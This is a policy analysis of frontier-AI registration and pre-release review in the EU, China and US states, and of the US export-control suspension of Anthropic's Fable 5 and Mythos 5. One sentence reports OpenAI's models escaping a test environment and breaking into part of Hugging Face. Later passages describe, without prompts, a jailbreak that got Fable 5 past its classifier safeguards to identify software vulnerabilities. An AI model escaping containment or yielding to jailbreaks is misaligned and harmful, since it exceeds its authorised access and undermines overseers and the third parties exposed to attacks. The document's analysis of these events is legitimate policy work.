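Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider, the company that puts the model on the European market, must then notify the European Commission. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, gives the provider two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. Developers usually plan their compute before a large training run, so the duty can arise months before launch.

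The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. Article 52, as published by Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets.

Listing does not keep a model off the market, but it gives the provider extra duties to test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and the Commission can decline to carry one out.

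These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models.

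The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

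That last power comes from Article 93, which oddly sets a weaker written test for it than for a milder measure. Before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. To have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, the Commission needs only to find the step "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a request to reduce risks, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Providers can go to the EU courts, but an ordinary case usually takes more than a year, and a model may be out of date by then.

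So far the Commission seems mostly to have asked questions. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of safety incidents and their effects on Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter that urges EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. Its signatories want the EU to check companies' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on what companies declare about themselves.

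An incident in July shows how much the system relies on companies coming forward. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI told the AI Office. But Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. The accounts could both be true if the blog post came before OpenAI's report to the office.

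The European system first requires developers to notify the Commission, and later requires them to provide evidence. The Commission can't block a launch by failing to reply, but it can act alone against a model that is already on sale. No other regulator can take its place, and developers anywhere in the world can avoid its authority only by staying out of the EU market. The public list should contain few secrets, but the files behind it could contain many, since Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model's source code.

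### China: a filing that works as an approval

Chinese officials call their system *bei'an*, or filing for the record, which is legally distinct from a licence in China. A company that offers generative AI to the public must file the algorithm with the central regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the generative service with that regulator's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

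The duty covers services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", in the translation used by Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Almost any public chatbot could fit that description, and there is no compute threshold. However, the rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

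On paper, the algorithm filing is close to a duty to notify the regulator. The provider files within ten working days of starting the service, and the regulator has thirty working days to record a complete application or explain what is missing. The filing for generative services is more demanding. The company must assess its own model's security and submit the results, and in practice it waits for the regulator to finish before opening the service to the public. In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by offering companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is still longer than an office would need just to record what companies sent.

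The regulator also sets conditions on what a model may say. The 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard turned such conditions into numerical tests. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The standard covers discrimination and privacy as well as political content, but a model that freely discusses forbidden political subjects would fail.

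The list has grown quickly:

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The earliest totals come from Cui (2025), the 2025 totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, compared with 48 in January and February.

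China has clearly not used the system to reserve the market for a few companies. But the regulator reports only completed filings, not refusals, so its totals don't show how many companies gave up or retrained their models until they passed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the regulator turns applicants away, or why.

Applications in the right-hand column use a model that another company has already filed. Their developers register with a local office instead of completing the full filing. This helps small firms but also ties them to the approved models. If the regulator removed a popular model from the list, every application registered using that model would presumably have to switch to another. A developer who wants to build a public service on an unfiled foreign model cannot use the lighter procedure.

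Once an application is available, it must display the model's name and filing or registration number prominently or on its product page. Officials, app stores and customers can then quickly spot an unlisted product. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse. That figure covers various violations, so it does not show how many products were unlisted.

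China's registration requirement is best classed as a permit, despite its name. AI services offered to the public must go through it, and no other body offers an alternative. The grounds for stopping a service are broad enough to include its political content. A company can in principle challenge the regulator under general administrative law, but the AI rules provide no appeal of their own.

### California, New York and Illinois: publish a plan and report on it

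None of the three American state laws creates a list of approved models. Developers instead publish documents about their models and send other reports to the state confidentially. California passed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December and, according to IAPP, amended it in March 2026 to align it with California's law. The governor of Illinois signed a third law on 6 July 2026. These laws are separate from Executive Order 14409, which concerns federal review of models before release.

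All three apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which KPMG (2026) defines as one that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A developer can work out both figures without waiting for an official's opinion.

In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Brookings, the framework must cover topics such as independent assessments, the security of unreleased weights and the response to incidents. Before releasing a frontier model, any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on what the model can do and how people may use it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that companies have met this duty if they already include this information in their system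 cards, the documents many publish alongside a new model.

The state receives some information that the public does not. Large developers must send it their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. The Office of Emergency Services collects these reports and sends a summary to the governor and the legislature. But the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the summary to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. CalMatters (2025) describes the law as stopping short of full public visibility.

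SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning events that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The law does not set a safety standard, so a company could apparently comply with a weak plan if it described the plan truthfully. But the company may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

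This restraint was deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and a way to shut models down. He then convened a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach known as "trust but verify". According to the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting SB 53 into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

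Verification is the weak part of these laws. According to the law firm Akerman, neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (Stanford Law School, 2026) finds that SB 53 has no dedicated regulator and spreads the work among several bodies. New York has created an oversight office. Illinois has gone furthest by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). That requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

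The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its published protocols, not whether a model is safe enough to release. Illinois therefore requires developers to provide evidence, whereas California and New York mostly require them to give notice. The audits could still slow developers down if only two or three firms were qualified to do them.

No state official can order a model off the market under these laws. Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's law, so private citizens can't sue under it. California's attorney general can also seek civil penalties, but a court decides whether the company must pay.

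Developers may also get some choice of overseer. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes provisions in all three laws that let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. That would reduce duplicate paperwork, but if most developers switched to the same federal standard, one national office could receive reports that now go to several states.

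*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) makes a proposal with a similar trade-off, in which states would share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A company would find it harder to satisfy one friendly office and mislead the rest if more offices read its reports. But the reports would be stored in one place, where they could be exposed together in a breach like that of the FBI's wiretap network.

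### The features that turn a list into a permit

The three systems compare as follows:

| Feature | European Union | China | American states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | No | Yes, in practice | No |
| Test for entry | 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision | Influence on public opinion or ability to mobilise people | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
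| Who can remove a model | The Commission | The regulator | Nobody, under these laws |
| Official deadline | Not needed to launch | Thirty working days for the algorithm filing | Not needed to launch |
| Appeal | EU courts | General administrative law | State courts decide on penalties |
| Kind of duty | Notice, then evidence | Permission | Notice, plus evidence in Illinois from 2028 |

Requiring approval before launch matters most, because every other weakness in the system, such as a missing deadline, can then delay a launch. A legislature that wants advance review can limit the delay by letting the developer launch if the office has not objected within a fixed period.

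The power to delist a model can have much the same effect as requiring approval in advance. Under Article 93, a European provider can launch without asking, but its customers know that the Commission could later have the model withdrawn. A cautious company might therefore clear its plans with the AI Office first, and this could become common practice even though the law doesn't require it. How likely this is depends on how precisely the Commission explains its first decisions to restrict a model.

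Vague entry tests give officials power over who is regulated. A numerical threshold is more predictable, but someone has to update it as AI improves. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition burdens relatively harmless models. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. In California, the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature to change which companies the law covers. This is slower, but it prevents the department from expanding the law on its own.

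Whether a registry becomes a permit also depends heavily on whether companies want to be on it. In China, a product without a filing number may be illegal, so business customers, app stores and investors all have reason to demand one, which makes the list harder to avoid. A place on the EU's list marks a model as potentially dangerous and brings more work, so providers would rather stay off it and few customers would insist on it. Commercial pressure seems much less likely to turn a registry like the EU's into a permit.

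CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest American state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Yet Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that models have undergone appropriate safety tests before allowing their deployment. Such a government could easily turn California's pre-release report into an application for permission to launch, because developers already have to publish it before launch.

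The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for models with published weights, because no regulator can recall them. For a model that runs only on the company's servers, letting regulators suspend it quickly, subject to review, would achieve most of what a permit could without delaying other launches.

### What registration costs small and open developers

Most small developers fall below the compute thresholds. Suppose one AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^25 operations would then take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million, and one of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but on this estimate a well-funded start-up could fall under the EU's presumption, whereas the American threshold would probably affect mostly very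 large companies. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross both thresholds.

Reliable figures for the cost of the paperwork are scarce. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, argues that rules for the largest models still affect the small companies that build on them. This is plausible, since a supplier can pass on its costs or delay a release, but that doesn't show the effect is large. In China the main measurable burden is delay. A two-month delay matters more to a start-up with six months of cash than to an established company.

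The EU's maximum fine can be a larger share of turnover for a small provider than for a large one. The limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory lose 30% of it, while a very large company could lose at most 3%. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small firm is unlikely to face the maximum for a minor fault.

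Lawmakers have written several exemptions. New York's law excludes accredited universities doing academic research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. A California developer with a large model but less than $500 million in revenue still has to report incidents and publish a transparency report, but not a safety framework.

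The AI Act also exempts providers of free, open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. A small open-weight developer gets relief until its model is powerful enough to compete with the leaders, and then has the same duties as a company with thousands of employees. That is defensible on safety grounds, but the small developer will find it especially hard to monitor and report serious incidents, because it may earn nothing from other people's copies of its model and cannot control how people use them.

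## Government review before release in the United States

None of the three American state laws lets an official take a model off the market, but the federal government did so in June 2026 with a letter from the Commerce Department. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced AI models and expressly imposed no licensing requirement. The department sent the letter under export control law rather than under that order. Congress wrote export control law to regulate the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders.

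### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), begins with a classified benchmark of a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

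Unlike the compute thresholds in the state laws, this test is secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the definition.

The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier version of the order proposed 90 days. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release typically follows the partner phase, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. For instance, a developer that planned a three-week trial with partners might launch about seven weeks after handing over the model.

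The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access can be valuable, since a bank that gets the model a month early can use it to find and fix its own security flaws before everyone else has the model. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and gives companies that aren't chosen no way to object.

If government testers decide that a model is dangerous, section 3 of the order also does not require the developer to fix it or delay the launch, and the testers have no deadline for telling the developer what they found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, and that sensitive details about models would accumulate in federal systems, where they could attract attackers. The breach of the FBI's wiretap network makes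 that second concern realistic.

Section 3(c) states that section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Fenwick reads this as barring the government from making the review mandatory, but the wording is narrower. It does not forbid officials to restrict a model under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers.

Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Presidents routinely include such a clause. A developer who believes officials have turned the voluntary review into a licence therefore cannot sue them for breaking the order, and would have to show that they broke another law.

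### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

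The government had seen the model before its release. Anthropic reports that it worked with US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear this would be the first test case for the executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). But the order was only a week old, and officials had not yet finished the framework it called for.

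On Friday 12 June, officials contacted Anthropic about a report from Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The administration asked Anthropic to take the model down. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's own employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. American citizens could in principle have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026),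 describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The permission applied to the institutions on a list attached to his letter, and covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements.

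The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The public had been able to use it for three days before losing access for more than two weeks. By the time it restored the model, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

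Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

1. It will give designated officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards.
2. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
3. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
4. It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

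Some of this only extended work the company was already doing. But in his final letter, quoted in the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. So the company now has a strong reason to keep promises that no statute requires of it, and the same officials will judge whether it has kept them.

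### Why officials acted, and what Anthropic disputes

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That would be a sensible reason for a short delay, because even a few weeks could help if a model can find serious flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

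Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct, telling Fox Business that the company had dismissed their first warnings and had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings and that the government had turned to export controls only after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered.

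Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. It says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix a problem. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, nobody could release a new frontier model, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

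The main factual question is whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tested could do the same, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

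Anthropic's account is easier to test than the government's, because other researchers with access to the report could repeat that comparison, while the government has not published its evidence, some of which may be classified. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose what to publish, and its first statement mentioned the minor flaws but not the exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, although they may not have seen everything that officials had.

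There are also rival explanations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes a claim that Anthropic angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. If the report is true, it would explain Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak alone does.

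Everyone involved had something at stake. Anthropic was losing sales of its newest product while preparing to offer shares to the public. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies computing power it needs, so Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that could hurt Anthropic. The administration wanted to show that developers should take its new order seriously, and it was already in a dispute with Anthropic.

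That dispute escalated in February, when the Defense Department moved to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the government wanted to use the AI it buys for any lawful purpose. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. An executive quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* (2026), apparently referring to this designation, says a federal judge found it was likely illegal retaliation for protected speech. The litigation was ongoing in the summer, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

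When the export order came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. His reaction makes a decision based on unpublished evidence much harder to trust. It does not prove that Lutnick acted in retaliation, since a government can have a real security concern about a company it dislikes.

### OpenAI's limited launch and the unpublished framework

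The White House's cyber and science policy offices slowed the release of GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI to limit it, without issuing an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request and called it the first of its kind before an American company's launch. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and had expected that it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

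OpenAI complied on 26 June, the same day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described the arrangement more mildly, saying that OpenAI had told the government which partners were taking part. But OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", saying that the process keeps the best tools from users and businesses. With the administration's approval, it released the model broadly on 9 July (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*), ending 13 days of restrictions.

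The following week, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models early. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen these partners through their own security programmes. The report relies on two unnamed people, one of whom said that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval.

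The report also covers Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse through which the government and companies find and fix software flaws. An unnamed source said that it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could have new models. The executive order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, but gave it no role in choosing who gets a model. If the source is right, a body that the president created to share information gained control over access to models within about six weeks.

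A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that all testing and meetings are voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This is hard to reconcile with events in June. Lutnick had approved a list of institutions that could use Mythos 5, and he wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The denial could still be accurate for later models if officials only make requests and companies choose to accept them.

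The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had still not published it on 13 October. That day, Conner listed among the open questions who had access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A company can therefore find it hard to tell whether an official's request goes beyond the framework.

People familiar with the process told Fortune that open-weight models appear to be outside the framework (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). This could help their developers, who would face fewer obstacles while trying to catch up with the leaders. But some of these companies do not know whether they could submit a model, and some people argue that being left out could be worse for them than being included. That would be plausible if government agencies or banks came to prefer reviewed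 models.

The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework was never going to be the right tool for those models. He has a point, since a voluntary American scheme can do little about a developer in Beijing that publishes its weights. But the government then has the most influence over the companies that cooperate with it.

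### Where the power to stop came from

Lutnick's power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations made under it. The Commerce Department's export bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for particular products, without the public notice and comment that a general rule would normally need. The bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is why the order affected Anthropic's own staff.

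It is doubtful whether this law covers someone in another country who sends questions to a model on an American server. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis plausible but dependent on exactly what the government was controlling. A model's weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its users.

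The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disagreed about. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

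In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but their approval is not required for the letter that makes a licence necessary.

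Testing before release played a small part in the suspension of Fable 5. It gave officials information about the model, but the suspension followed a report that Amazon's researchers produced after the launch. Lutnick could have sent the same letter even if CAISI had never existed. Critics of AI audits therefore can't fairly treat this case as an audit that turned into a veto. Officials also did not have to show that they had relied on any test, so supporters of audits can't assume that better testing would have prevented the suspension.

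However, the testers and the export bureau are both in the Commerce Department and answer to Lutnick, much as Clipper's two escrow agents answered to the same president. When a committee member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. A developer might reasonably worry that anything it shows CAISI could be used to support the next export order, and so share less.

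Refusing to take part is also risky. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they do not follow the order's voluntary pathway. But following something close to that pathway did not protect Anthropic. Developers have a reason to cooperate but no assurance that cooperation will keep their models available.

### Does this amount to licensing?

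The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government chooses the standards, decides who gets early access and influences when the public can use a model. The think tank also worries that, without public rules, officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under the current arrangements.

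People close to the administration have also been critical. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the government had arbitrarily and abruptly cut off foreign access to America's best models (Axios, 2026, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*). Sacks had helped keep formal licensing out of the executive order because he feared that the biggest developers would capture the regulator. He defended the action against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that restricting access to the best American models would undermine Trump's strategy (Axios, 2026, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

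Officials can reply that they acted quickly in a fast-moving situation, and that both companies were selling their models again within weeks. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation would necessarily improve national security. A flexible system has advantages when nobody knows what next month's models will be able to do. For example, a detailed rule about jailbreaks written in 2025 might have been useless by June 2026.

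Whether this review counts as licensing depends on whether a developer can release its model if the government never replies. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic could not legally offer Fable 5 to foreigners without a licence, which was a real permission requirement. OpenAI was legally free to ignore the request about GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's model. The public evidence about later models comes mainly from unnamed sources. The answer would be much clearer if a developer openly declined a request and released its model anyway.

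If this is licensing, it lacks the protections that a formal system usually has. An ordinary applicant can read the criteria, submit evidence, receive a decision and appeal it, but OpenAI had no application to file and no refusal to challenge.

The suspension also harmed customers. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government because its Canadian teams had lost access to the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that foreign governments and businesses learned from the suspension not to depend on American AI. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and promoted it as available across borders. Z.ai must have built the model long before the suspension, so its release is better evidence of how competitors used the suspension in their marketing than of how many customers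 left. But William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls have encouraged customers to look for alternatives before, and he lists encryption, satellites and night vision equipment as examples.

### What a statute would have changed

Two days before the suspension, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that this testing showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic therefore objected to how the government used its veto, rather than to the government having one.

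A law of this kind could have changed several parts of the process:

| Part of the decision | June 2026 | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | A published test of how much the model adds to what attackers can already do |
| Evidence | Verbal, by Anthropic's account | Written findings, with a classified part for a judge if necessary |
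| Time to respond | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | A fixed period, with a shorter one for emergencies |
| Approval | Commerce, without formal interagency review | Agreement from a body outside the department |
| Duration | Until Commerce changed its mind | Automatic expiry unless a court extends the order |
| Other developers | No similar order against a comparable model | The same test for every comparable model |

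The test of what a model adds would probably have mattered most. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the government would have failed that test and Fable 5 would have stayed online. If officials are right that the jailbreak gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, the government could have passed the test, and the model would still have gone offline. In either case, the government would have had to explain its decision to someone who could reject it.

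Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun to draft a jailbreak severity scale that could help with such a test. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. Legislators could use these criteria as a starting point. They should not let the companies do the scoring alone, since a company whose model is at risk of suspension has an interest in a low score.

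A right to appeal might have made less difference than it seems. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results that way. A developer loses customers every day its model is offline, so it has a strong reason to accept conditions. If it does, no court rules on whether the order was lawful. The 2018 Act also makes suing harder, because it exempts export control decisions from the statute courts normally use to review agency decisions. A company would have to argue that the government had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

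A better safeguard would be for Congress to let an official suspend a model for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. American judges already review secret surveillance applications at short notice, so a court could also handle classified evidence about a model. Because the government would have to go to court, the developer would not have to risk its next product launch to assert its legal rights.

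Legislation could also make matters worse. Officials have some reason to hesitate now because it is unclear whether export law covers remote access. A statute that simply settled the question in their favour would remove that reason, and the House bill on remote access would extend the government's jurisdiction in this way. Officials might also be tempted to use a clear power to block models, even one with good safeguards, more often than the improvised power they have now.

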